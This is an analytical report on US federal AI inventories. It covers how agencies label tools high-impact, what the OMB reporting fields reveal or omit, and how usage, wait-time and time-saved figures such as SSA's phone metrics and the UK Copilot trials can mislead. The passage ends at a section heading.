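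A system's label can depend on which office fills in the form. PATTERN, the Justice Department's score for prisoners' risk of reoffending, had two inventory entries in 2024, both labelled rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, although both described its output as a recidivism risk score.

A difference like this can be legitimate, because the label applies to a use and two offices may use the same score differently. But the bureau holds the prisoners, so it would seem to have the stronger case for the label. OMB's list also includes both risk assessments about individuals and determinations related to recidivism. Veterans Affairs also labelled its two entries for Vivid ultrasound machines differently. Both list the same output and were labelled rights- and safety-impacting in 2024, but only one is labelled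 high-impact in 2025, with no explanation.

These problems existed before the 2025 wording. Analysts at Just Security, writing about the 2024 rules, objected that DHS had not labelled some systems rights-impacting even though they clearly affected people's rights.

### The case for a narrow label

Agencies have good reasons not to label every system high-impact. For each high-impact use, an agency has to test the tool, write an impact assessment, find a reviewer who did not help develop it, get an official to sign off on the risk, train the operators and monitor the results. Few people in government can do this work well. Brookings found only 160 federal listings since the start of 2025 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Reviewing software that drafts job adverts leaves these people less time to review facial recognition. Some commenters on the 2023 draft raised a similar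 concern, telling OMB that its definitions could cover innocuous uses.

A decision also arguably does not rest on the software's output if an official reads the evidence and reaches a conclusion that stands up without the software.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, developed that argument at length in August 2026. Its blog post, OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, complains that the government takes 87 days on average to hire someone and that agencies had been "overly cautious" in reading the high-impact standard. In the accompanying memorandum, OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), it lists four kinds of use that it considers generally not high-impact:

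- drafting job announcements and related documents
- supporting officials who evaluate applicants, for instance by summarising résumés
- checking files for missing paperwork before an offer
- analysing completed hiring rounds in aggregate

OPM's test is more careful than the Justice Department's sentence. Human oversight takes a tool out of the high-impact class only if an official independently reviews the underlying record, evaluates the reasoning and can justify the result from the record. Where officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without doing so, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. It must do the same when nobody can trace a score back to the applicant's own answers. OPM wrote the memorandum in consultation with OMB, but the assessments are not official OMB determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

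The memorandum also includes model wording for agencies to adapt, with a blank for the facts of the workflow. Agencies may use it to give better reasons than they did in 2025, or they may treat it as another sentence to copy. As of January 2026, ICE had labelled its résumé-scoring tool high-impact (it has since retired the tool). An agency with a similar tool could now use the template to argue that its tool is not high-impact.

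Quinn Anex-Ries, who follows these inventories at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step. Anex-Ries worried most about applicant evaluation, where AI summaries and recommendations can strongly influence who gets a job without the agency having to apply the safeguards. The memorandum states that a high-impact label does not prohibit agencies from using a tool.

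### Triage tools

The argument that a system is not high-impact because a person makes the decision is weakest for tools that sort cases before a person sees them. For example, a Social Security model moves strong disability applications to the front of the queue. An official still decides whether to approve each claim on the medical evidence, so the model's score is not a principal basis for approval. But the score is close to the whole basis for deciding which claim to open first.

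OMB's definition covers "decisions or actions", and moving a claim up a queue is an action. The definition also requires a significant effect on people, so this model's label should depend on how much longer everyone else waits.

Social Security has two other models that flag claims with a "high likelihood of error" for closer review. Someone whose mistaken refusal goes unflagged may never get that review, without any official deciding to withhold it. The section on risk in OMB's M-25-21 covers this kind of case by including AI that "silently declines to take an action".

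Agencies don't agree on how to label triage tools. Das and colleagues found that almost half of those in the inventory were labelled high-impact. For the rest, a person makes each final decision. Brookings found that some uses had lost the label, including machine learning that sorts threats for FBI field offices.

Under OPM's own test, it is fairly clear that an agency should treat software that ranks job applicants as high-impact if officials read only the top files. Suppose 500 people apply for a post, software ranks them, and an official carefully reads the top 30 files. For those 30, the official's reading can justify the result. For the other 470, the ranking is the only reason nobody opened the file. The agency could avoid the label by having officials read all 500 applications, but then the software would save far less time. OPM also asks agencies to check accuracy by sampling, especially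 where a determination would remove an applicant. A good sample would expose a bad ranking, but some applications would still go unread.

Not every sorting tool needs the full set of safeguards. Software that sorts office email also determines what people read first, but a late reply rarely has a legal or material effect on anyone. A workable rule would be to classify each tool by what happens to the people or cases it ranks low. The use is high-impact if they lose a job, a benefit or a second review, even when an official signs every decision, but not if they only wait a day longer.

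An agency cannot tell from a description of the workflow whether officials really review the record independently, because that depends on what they do in practice. OPM's model wording commits the agency to revisit its determination if an audit shows that the review steps are not working as documented. But once an agency has decided that a tool is not high-impact, M-25-21 no longer requires the monitoring that might show the decision was wrong.

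## Reading the questions and the answers

OMB's 2025 guidance lists 32 fields for an entry, of which 23 are general and nine are the risk questions for deployed high-impact uses.

### The 32 fields

The fields in OMB's guidance sort into description, process and outcome like this:

| Kind | Subject | Fields | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Identity | ID, name, agency, bureau, email address, whether to withhold the entry from the public | 6 |
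| Description | Status | Stage of development, high-impact label, start date | 3 |
| Description | Purpose | Topic area, type of AI, problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs | 5 |
| Description | Making and data | Vendor or in-house, data for training and evaluation, link to open data, personal information, demographic variables, custom code, link to open code | 7 |
| Description | Possible harm | Potential impacts and how the agency identified them | 1 |
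| Process | Approvals | Security authorisation, link to a privacy impact assessment | 2 |
| Process | Safeguards | Pre-deployment testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeal process, steps to consult users and the public | 8 |
| Outcome | | None | 0 |

The nine risk questions cover possible harm and safeguards. OMB's combined public file has 36 columns instead of 32 because it puts the names of the vendor and the authorised system in separate columns, and adds the agency's abbreviation and the written reason for the "presumed high-impact but not high-impact" label.

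Two of the descriptive fields come close to outcomes, but both are forecasts. An agency writes what it hopes the tool will do under "expected benefits" and what could go wrong under "potential impacts." It can fill in both on the day it buys the software, and the form doesn't require it to report later what happened.

In the other eight risk questions, OMB asks whether the agency has tested the tool, assessed its impact and had it independently reviewed. It also asks whether the agency has a monitoring process, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal route, and what it has done to consult people. Agencies answer all eight from menus. Some of the options are informative, such as those for independent review, which identify the reviewer or record a waiver. But OMB does not ask for an accuracy figure, an error rate, a count of appeals or the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations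 that officials do not follow.

Suppose two agencies each use software to check 10,000 benefit claims a year for fraud. One agency's software wrongly flags 200 claims, or 2%, and the other's wrongly flags 2,000, or 20%. Both agencies tested their software before launch, wrote an impact assessment, found a reviewer, trained their staff, set up monitoring and opened an appeal route. Both write, under potential impacts, that a false positive could delay a valid payment. Their answers to all nine questions are identical, so a reader can't tell which agency's software makes more errors. A count of successful appeals would help. If one in ten wrongly flagged people appealed and won, the first agency would report 20 successful appeals and the second 200.

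The second agency's own test might have exposed the problem, but an agency answers "yes" to the testing question whatever the test found. It also does not have to report what result it would have accepted.

The process answers are still worth having. If an agency admits that it has not tested a tool, readers learn that nobody knows whether the tool is wrong 2% or 20% of the time. OMB also has a reasonable ground for not requiring one standard number. An error rate for software that reads breast scans means something different from an error rate for a translation app, and a column that mixed the two would mislead people who sorted it. But OMB could still ask agencies to describe test results in their own words, as they already can for a tool's outputs and benefits.

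### From 62 columns to 36

In 2023, agencies filled in ten columns, all descriptive. Das and colleagues mapped every field across the three releases and found that the public file grew to 62 columns in 2024 and shrank to 36 in 2025.

The cut was smaller than it looks from those numbers. Eleven of the 62 columns were only for explaining an answer of "other" or "no". OMB also replaced four dates with one and removed a block of questions about computing resources, such as how long a team had waited for developer tools. The Justice Department had left four of them blank for all 189 of its entries. The block could help OMB find agencies that were short of equipment, but it was of little use to a citizen who wanted to know whether a tool worked.

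The changes to the risk questions matter more. OMB kept seven of the 13 questions from 2024 in some form, dropped the other six and added two new ones. It also dropped a separate question on performance information. The original wording is in OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024).

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | In operational or real-world settings, for performance and effect on people | Before deployment |
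| Consultation | With groups that the AI affects | With end users and the public |
| Contesting a result | A fallback and escalation process | An appeal process |
| Performance information | Whether colleagues in the agency could review it | No question |
| Human involvement | Whether the AI could act without it | No question |
| Disparities between groups | Steps to detect and reduce them | No question |
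| Notice | How the agency tells people that it is using AI | No question |
| Opt-out | Whether people could choose a human instead | No question |
| Operator training | No question | Whether it is sufficient and periodic |
| Fail-safe | No question | Whether an appropriate one exists |

None of the dropped questions produced an outcome measure either. The one on performance information came closest, because an agency could truthfully answer yes only if someone had written the metrics down. In 2024, 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation, 31.9% reported limited documentation and 16.3% reported none. Readers could see which agencies had metrics, but not the metrics themselves.

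Only the question on disparities required agencies to describe, in their own words, how they had compared a model's performance between groups of people. In 2025 OMB added civil rights to the wording of the monitoring question, so an agency that still makes the comparison can count it as monitoring. But agencies answer that question by choosing from a menu, so they cannot report the results of the comparison there.

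Notice and opt-out affect how to interpret answers to the questions that were kept. A person who doesn't know that software scored their file has little reason to appeal, so an agency with a working appeal process but no notice could truthfully report that the process exists and that nobody has complained.

Now that the question on human involvement is gone, readers have to piece the answer together from free text. In 2024, agencies answered for more than 60% of entries that the AI could not act without a person. That year Veterans Affairs helpfully compared Nediser, a radiology tool, to a trainee doctor whose draft reports a senior radiologist reviews. In 2025 the department replaced that description with a statement that the tool "always requires human in the loop", so readers no longer learn which human is involved or what that person does.

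The added questions are limited improvements. Previously, nobody outside an agency could see whether it had trained the people who act on a tool's output. The new questions also closely follow the minimum practices in OMB's 2025 memorandum, which, as FedScoop lists them, include training and fail-safes but no opt-out. Part of the cut to the form therefore results from the change in the rules, and OMB would have had to go beyond its own requirements to keep asking about opt-outs.

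### How agencies answered

The shorter form worked fairly well for the general questions. Among the entries that had to say whether the agency or a contractor built the system, blanks fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025. Nearly every entry (99.3%) named a type of AI, up from 44.4% in 2023. But the answers are less detailed, because agencies now choose "classical machine learning" from a list instead of writing the name of a method.

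Fewer blanks did not always mean more information. Of the entries that had to list demographic variables, 57.6% left the field empty in 2024 and 34.5% did in 2025. But the number that named any such variable fell from 65 to 36. Many of the rest contained a general assurance of legal compliance.

Agencies did much worse on the risk questions. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 file lacked some of the required information. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question on potential impacts blank in 102 entries (44.9%) and reported established training for operators in only 18.1%.

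Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks on potential impacts. Those 94 entries were probably all of its deployed high-impact uses, because two months later it reported 90 such uses and said it had moved four others out of deployment. If so, the other agencies had about 133 deployed high-impact uses and left potential impacts blank for eight of them, or 6%. Veterans Affairs also left the training question blank for every entry, and excluding the department would raise the share reporting established training to about 31%. Justice answered that question for every entry, always reporting that training was in progress.

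One department cannot account for the overall figure of 85% in the same way. Even if every Veterans Affairs entry was incomplete, roughly three quarters of the other entries must have been too.

Many of the agencies that described potential impacts told readers very little. In its entry for a résumé-screening tool already in use, ICE wrote that "potential impacts will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". Many Justice entries gave a stock sentence about the department's governance practices instead of describing the harm. Others described a kind of error and the staff who would deal with it, such as trained personnel working through a queue of unresolved cases. Customs and Border Protection was more candid about its Passenger Security Assessment Model, naming false positives, false negatives and the risk that bias could "disproportionately target certain types of travelers". But it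 did not explain who reviews a flagged traveller or how anybody would notice a missed one, and like the rest it did not estimate how often either error happens.

Some answers also seem to have changed because of the office reporting them, not the software. Das and colleagues looked at systems for which agencies had to answer the same questions in 2024 and 2025. On four questions, about data, personal information, security authorisation and how the agency had obtained the system, the Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that vanished. The Interior Department went from mostly reporting that its systems had a security authorisation (75.4%) to mostly reporting that they did not (88.4%). So many systems are unlikely to have lost their authorisation in a year. More probably, someone at Interior read the question differently,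 since an AI tool can be part of a larger system that holds the authorisation.

The 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score, a Veterans Affairs tool, listed the patient data that went into the tool, from laboratory results to social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status as model inputs. The 2025 entry left all of this blank. The public now has less information about the tool, though there is no sign that the tool itself changed.

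### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Blanks in the January 2026 files did not prove that agencies were breaking the rules, because the safeguards were not due until 3 April and the work could still be under way. For example, FedScoop reported that ICE had already deployed Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from photographs, when it listed the app's impact assessment as unfinished and its potential impacts as not yet identified.

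OMB told agencies to update their inventories to show that they had met the deadline. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and by mid-April the position of some of them was this:

| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | One use, with all practices in place |
| Veterans Affairs | All nine answers filled in for 90 deployed uses; four others moved to pre-deployment or retired |
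| NASA | One use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | One use retired; two others with no information on appeals |
| EPA | One deployed use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| General Services Administration | No risk levels in its inventory |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory |

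Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. NASA's spokesperson said its one use had the proper guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with the unfinished items in its file. EPA said it was coordinating across offices to confirm the status of its systems. The Energy Department avoided the questions for its two deployed high-impact uses by changing their labels. It also recorded one of the government's few waivers, which covered the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had not classed the tool as high-impact.

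Veterans Affairs made the largest single improvement. With its April answers in the combined file, the share of deployed high-impact uses with nothing under potential impacts would drop from 44.9% to about 4%. The higher figure therefore reflects what the department published in the winter, not what it publishes now. In February, when its file left out the risk answers altogether, the department pointed to "stronger governance" in a statement reported in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). That claim may have been true, but readers could not check it against the risk answers until April.

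Homeland Security's absence drew the most attention. The department had been operating at limited capacity during a partial shutdown of more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected this as an excuse because everyone had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that agencies had been working on much the same safeguards since March 2024.

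The department posted its update in July, with the risk answers for its high-impact uses generally filled in. ICE changed the status of a translation tool for immigration interviews from pre-deployment to deployed and gave a start date of June 2025, a year before the public inventory listed it as operating. Anex-Ries's colleague Tom Bowman told FedScoop that the new entry was "what a good disclosure looks like", because it named the vendor, the risks and the measures against them. He also thought ICE had kept the tool from the public for that year, deliberately or not.

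The Transportation Security Administration put its Answer Engine, a screening tool, into use on 11 June and reported that an appeal process was "not applicable". Bowman found this inconsistent, because a wrong result could stop someone travelling or lead to their detention. The agency also deleted its entry for AskTSA, which had helped staff sort customer queries since December 2024. If the agency had stopped using the tool, it should have listed it as retired. The department gave no reason for the deletion and did not reply to FedScoop's request for comment.

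Nobody outside the department can tell what happened to its high-impact tools between April and July. The department may have finished the safeguards on time but published late, suspended tools while it caught up, or kept using them without the safeguards, which the memorandum forbids. An agency that filled in its answers late would leave the same record in all three cases, because OMB does not ask when each safeguard took effect.

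### The Hurricane Score, 2024 to 2026

ICE's Hurricane Score, which estimated how likely a person outside detention was to abscond, had one of the more complete entries in the 2025 inventory, with answers to all nine risk questions. A website that republishes Homeland Security's data reproduces the full entry under the title *Hurricane Score*. According to the entry, ICE built the model in-house from closed cases to find patterns associated with past absconding, and an officer or analyst entered a person's details during a periodic case review.

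The public had learned most of what it knew about the score a year earlier, in November 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported on a letter from Eric Hysen, then Homeland Security's chief AI officer, to the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law. Hysen said the model used factors such as a person's number of violations, time in the programme and whether they had a travel document. He stressed that it informed officers' decisions and did not make them.

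Hysen (2024) gave a fuller account that December in *AI at DHS*. The score had to meet OMB's safeguards by 1 December 2024 or be shut down, and the department's review found that the algorithm was "not being sufficiently tested for bias in the output". By then, ICE had been using it for more than five years. Hysen's team and ICE compared the scores with records of who had absconded to see whether accuracy varied by age, gender or nation of origin. He concluded that the score "does not exhibit demographic bias" and met the safeguards.

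That test is the closest thing to an outcome measure in the score's public history, and it was done because of the 2024 requirements. Hysen published the conclusion without the figures. To compare accuracy between groups, the team must have calculated it for each group, so the department had the numbers that would show how well the score worked. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean high accuracy. A score that is right about 60% of men and 60% of women passes a test for bias between the sexes but is wrong about 40% of people.

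Das and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 entries and found several unexplained changes. In 2024 ICE named false positives and bias as the main sources of uncertainty, and described error analysis and performance monitoring as its response to both. In 2025 it named only false positives, and its response was that officers treated the score as one factor among many. Country of origin also disappeared from the list of demographic inputs, leaving sex and age. Readers can't tell whether ICE removed it from the model, which would mean Hysen's test applied to an older version of the software, or only from the list, which would make the entry misleading.

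ICE's answer on contesting a score also changed. In 2024 it reported an established fallback and escalation process. In 2025 it chose a menu option under which "Law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" ruled out an appeal. Das and colleagues take this to mean that the law prevents one, but the option covers three different reasons, and "operational limitations" could mean little more than that appeals would be inconvenient.

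The remaining answers were mostly favourable. ICE reported that it had tested the model, assessed its impact, trained its operators and set up sufficient monitoring. It marked the question on a fail-safe as not applicable. The independent reviewer was the department's chief AI officer, whose team had helped run the bias tests the year before. ICE listed usability testing under feedback, which presumably involved the officers who saw the scores, not the people who were scored.

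ICE retired the score in July 2026. The department may have found it inaccurate, changed the supervision programme or bought a replacement, and the 2025 answers are consistent with each of these explanations.

### Results that stay inside agencies

Agencies may know much more than they publish. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs might have taken the same care with its systems in 2025 as before and chosen to release less about it. But the missing detail made her much less confident that it had.

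Some evidence supports the more generous reading, including the bias tests on the Hurricane Score. Another example comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, which has a tool that detects personal information in data. On auditors' recommendation, the agency drew up performance measures for the tool in September 2024. GAO reports that they include the rate of false detections and the time from detection to sharing the data. The agency therefore has an official metric for the kind of error rate a citizen might look for in the inventory, but OMB's form has no field for it.

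Homeland Security has published performance results outside its inventory. Under a departmental directive, it issued a report reviewing eight priority uses of face recognition and face capture, drawing on direct tests of the systems, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Such systems made up 14 of the department's 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses in December 2024, and for those the report is a better source than the inventory.

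But in other cases the agency did not have the information either. In 2024, Homeland Security asked OMB for more time on five tools that officers were already using. Hysen said this was partly to get information from the vendors about how accurate the models were and how they would monitor performance. The five included software that Customs and Border Protection used to search social media for information about particular people, and a body scanner whose alerts could lead to a pat-down.

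## Judging figures for use and time saved

Agencies publish many more figures about their AI in news releases and on performance pages than in their inventories. The common figures come from a few kinds of record, and each kind can support only a limited conclusion.

| Figure | How agencies collect it | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | The software logs who opened it in a set period | How many licences sit idle |
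| Prompts or actions | The software logs each request | How heavily staff use the tool |
| Documents or cases processed | The case system counts what passed through | How many people an error could reach |
| Hours saved | Staff estimate them, or someone times the work with and without the tool | Whether staff find the tool useful, or how much faster a timed task went |
| Calls handled | The phone system records how each call ended | How many calls ended without an employee |

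None of these figures shows whether the work was right.

### Who counts as a user

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs USAi, a shared platform where federal agencies can try several companies' AI models. GSA's *AI in action* (2025) describes it as a way to test models before choosing one, at no up-front cost. The platform records what its users do, and Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said that participating agencies get "full access to the broad telemetry". Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026) reported in February that GSA hoped to publish results from the first six months.

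In June, a GSA official told a conference that more than 25 agencies were using USAi and that GSA planned to add 60 by the end of the year, according to the trade news site MeriTalk (2026). An agency where a dozen people have tried the platform adds as much to that count as one where ten thousand use it daily. The difference matters more now because GSA plans to charge for USAi from fiscal year 2027, which began in October. MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026) reported that officials were still trying to understand what the platform was worth. Usage logs would help an agency decide how many seats to pay for, but they can't show whether USAi's answers were any good.

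Even a count of people depends on the period chosen. From 30 September to 31 December 2024 the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) counts anyone who used the assistant in the previous 30 days as active, which gives a figure of about 80% of licence holders. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12, had 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), found that 64% of holders used the assistant in an average week and 30% on an average working day. Users averaged 72 actions over the 63 working days of the pilot, or slightly more than one a day. A department could therefore report that most of its staff are active users of the tool when most of them do not use it on most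 days.

### Social Security's telephone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) moved its national 800 number to a new phone platform in August 2024. The platform includes a chatbot that answers 74 common questions. In the summer of 2025 the agency stopped publishing some of its figures, including callback wait times, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SSA Office of the Inspector General to investigate. The office's auditors recalculated the monthly figures for fiscal year 2025 from the platform's data. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), their report, concluded that the published numbers were accurate and that service had improved.

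They also explained how the agency calculates its main measure, the average speed of answer. When the expected wait is longer than five minutes, the system offers to call the person back. If the caller accepts the first offer, SSA enters a wait of zero minutes in the average, however long the callback takes. The audit has separate figures for people who stayed on the line and people who waited for a callback:

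| Month | Published average | Stayed on hold | Waited for a callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 13 minutes | 51 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| January 2025 | 30 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |

Over the year, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people on hold and reached 23.8 million by callback. The published average wait was about 15 minutes. Including the time people waited for callbacks, which averaged 109 minutes, raises it to roughly 93 minutes. That figure overstates the burden, since people can do other things while they wait for a callback, but it better measures how long it took to reach someone. All three columns also fell over the year, so the improvement was real.

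Another 25 million calls, more than a quarter of the total, ended without service and are not counted in these averages. Some callers hung up or got a busy message. Others accepted a callback that never came, because SSA cancels callbacks it has not made by the end of the day.

SSA announced the audit under the headline *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). The same week, Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) led with the gap between the average and the actual waits. Both headlines are fair to the audit. The auditors checked whether SSA had calculated its figures correctly, and it had, but a correctly calculated average can still leave out most of the time callers spend waiting.

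#### Calls handled by automation

SSA served 68 million callers in fiscal 2025, about 27 million (65%) more than the year before. Automation accounts for the entire increase. It handled about 300,000 calls a month in 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, or 31 million more over the year. Employees must therefore have answered roughly four million fewer calls than in 2024.

The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figures come from an older phone system and the auditors did not check them. Until April 2025, SSA also counted each automated response as a call, so a person who asked two questions could be counted twice. If the yearly total still includes those double counts, the 65% increase is too high. In the five months after the correction, SSA served an average of 5.1 million callers a month. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 50% above 2024.

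It is not a failure for employees to answer fewer calls if the chatbot solved the other callers' problems, but SSA has little evidence on whether it did. Among people who spoke to an employee and answered a survey afterwards, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. SSA does not offer that survey to people who dealt only with the automated system. It collects their views through a general form on its website. The agency counts a call as abandoned in the automated system when the caller hangs up without giving a response or completing a task. A caller who answered a prompt, got nothing useful and gave up therefore seems to count as served.

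KFF Health News found complaints on SSA's Facebook page about an uncooperative bot, though people who got what they needed rarely post about it. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare campaigns against cuts to Social Security. Its *Fact Checking the Frankster 2.0* quotes the policy analyst Kathleen Romig, who calls the agency's claims a "statistical sleight of hand" because callers sent to self-service no longer count as waiting. The audit supports her on the method, since the average covers only people who have asked for an employee, but it contains no evidence that SSA designed the measure to deceive.

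The chatbot is also only one possible cause of the shorter waits. In July 2025, SSA began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the 800 number, which raised the number of people available to answer by about a quarter. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July. Those employees do none of their usual work on days they take calls, and the auditors did not examine how that affected the field offices.

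#### Three starting points for one year

In 2026 the agency announced its progress three times, each time comparing it with a different figure for fiscal 2024. In May, Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 6.6 minutes, down 84% from 42. In August, Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes for July, down 98% from 34. In October the agency reported 5.6 minutes for the full year, down almost 80% from 28, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

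Only the October comparison is between two full years. The audit shows that the average peaked at 42 minutes in November 2023 and had already fallen to 12 minutes by September 2024. The May figure would be a 76% reduction from the year's average of 28 minutes. The August release compares a single month with what it presents as a whole year, and it does not explain where 34 comes from.

In that release, SSA also says its improvements saved the public nearly 50 million hours of waiting, but it doesn't show the calculation. The phone line can explain only part of that total. If 33 million callers a year had each waited 28 minutes for an employee and now waited none, they would save about 15 million hours. The other 35 million hours must come from elsewhere, such as visits to field offices or callers who used the chatbot and never joined the queue. A reader can't check the total without knowing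 which of these SSA included and what wait it assumed for each.

### Minutes saved, according to the people who saved them

The best-known figure from the British trial is that Copilot saved its users 26 minutes a day. The Government Digital Service got it from a survey that 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders answered near the end of the trial. Respondents chose a band for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. They calculated that the saving would amount to 13 working days a year.

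The people who answered the survey were keener on the assistant than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas in any given month about 20% of licence holders didn't use it. If the respondents estimated correctly and nobody else saved any time, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about nine minutes. The true figure could be anywhere between nine and 26 minutes, or outside that range if respondents misjudged how long tasks would otherwise have taken. The report warns that the savings are self-reported, but ministers told Parliament that the experiment had used "a robust methodology" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025).

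The Department for Business and Trade studied its part of the same trial in more detail. It gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department got 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%, covering 1,424 uses.

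Analysts then corrected for two things left out of the larger survey. They counted time as lost if a person didn't use what Copilot produced, or did the task only because they had Copilot. With this correction, the average saving on a data-analysis task fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and generating an image went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours. Staff lost 0.6 hours per task when they used Copilot to schedule meetings, although respondents to the cross-government survey believed it saved them nine minutes on such work.

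To check the diaries, the department also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
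| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each cell has only two or three people, so one unusually good Excel user could account for the last row, and the department tells readers to treat the results with caution. The design is still worth copying because it measures time and correctness on the same piece of work. Measuring time alone would have made Copilot look like a great help with slides.

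The evaluation became known for finding no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity. That is weaker than finding that productivity did not improve. The department wrote that productivity gains were not a key aim and that it had collected limited data on them. It had no measurements from before the pilot, and its evidence from outside the pilot came from six colleagues without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement in colleagues with licences. Some users said they spent the time they saved on more strategic work, and others said they used it for a lunchtime walk.

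The Department for Work and Pensions came closer to a proper comparison. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, and adjusted statistically for differences in grade, age, job and enthusiasm for AI. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), gives a saving of 19 minutes a day. This seems to measure something different from the 26 minutes in the larger trial, because the department averaged the time over eight routine tasks. Two of those tasks, searching for information (26 minutes) and writing emails (25), already add up to 51 minutes. If 19 is the average per task, the eight together would come to about two and a half hours a day, but only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour when the department asked them directly.

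Staff volunteered for these licences or were nominated by colleagues, so a comparison group can't remove all the bias. The department measured quality by asking people how satisfied they were with their own work. A few users said checking Copilot's output cancelled out the time it saved.

### From saved minutes to a net figure

Suppose an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a year and a new tool saves 20 minutes on each. The gross saving is 200,000 minutes, or 3,333 hours, which is about two full-time jobs. If the tool also leads officials to get an extra 3% of claims wrong, and correcting each mistake takes five hours of staff time, the 300 extra mistakes take 1,500 hours to correct and the net saving is 1,833 hours. At an extra 667 mistakes, or 6.7% of claims, the office saves no time. If the tool prevents mistakes, the office saves more than 3,333 hours.

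Only the change in the error rate belongs in this sum, because the office was already paying to correct mistakes before it used the tool. To find that change, the office has to check a sample of decisions made with the tool and a comparable sample made without it.

The office's own accounts can also understate the harm from wrong decisions. If only 100 of the 300 people appeal, the office spends 500 hours on corrections and can report a net saving of 2,833 hours, while the other 200 decisions stay wrong. An office whose claimants seldom appeal will therefore look more efficient than one whose claimants know their rights and appeal, even if both make the same mistakes. The net saving also leaves out the money a wrongly refused person loses, which may be a month's rent.

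Saved time cuts costs or improves service only if the office makes use of it. An official who saves twenty minutes on a claim may start the next one sooner, read the current one more carefully, or take a break. The first use would raise the number of claims decided per official, which an agency can count without relying on staff estimates.

### Why the figures are worth keeping, and what a target does to them

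Use and speed are still worth measuring. A count of active users would show which tools the US inventory lists as deployed but hardly anyone uses. It also helps in judging how serious an error rate is, because a tool that is wrong 2% of the time harms far more people at a million uses than at a hundred. Speed matters because waiting is itself harmful. The Social Security Administration took an average of 229.5 days to process a first disability claim in fiscal 2024 and 194.7 days in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, according to figures it sent to a senator. Waiting five weeks less is a large benefit to someone too ill to work, provided that the decision is right.

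Such a figure becomes a problem when an agency turns it into a target. On its *Social Security performance* page, SSA set a goal of answering calls within an average of 18 minutes by the end of fiscal 2025 while increasing the percentage of calls answered. Including the percentage answered is a sensible safeguard, since an agency could otherwise meet the target by turning callers away. But because of how SSA counts callbacks, it can lower the average by persuading more people to accept one, even if the callbacks take just as long.

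A time target for deciding claims carries a greater risk, because it can reward wrong refusals. An official with a thin medical file can write to the hospital for one more record, which may take three weeks, or refuse the claim today. Refusing today improves the average processing time whether or not the decision is correct. If software has already suggested a refusal, accepting the suggestion is also quicker than challenging it. The former VA claims rater who often had to fix what the software had missed spent some of the time it saved him on that checking. If his managers had judged him only on the number of claims he finished, the checking would have counted against him.

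## Finding out how often decisions are wrong

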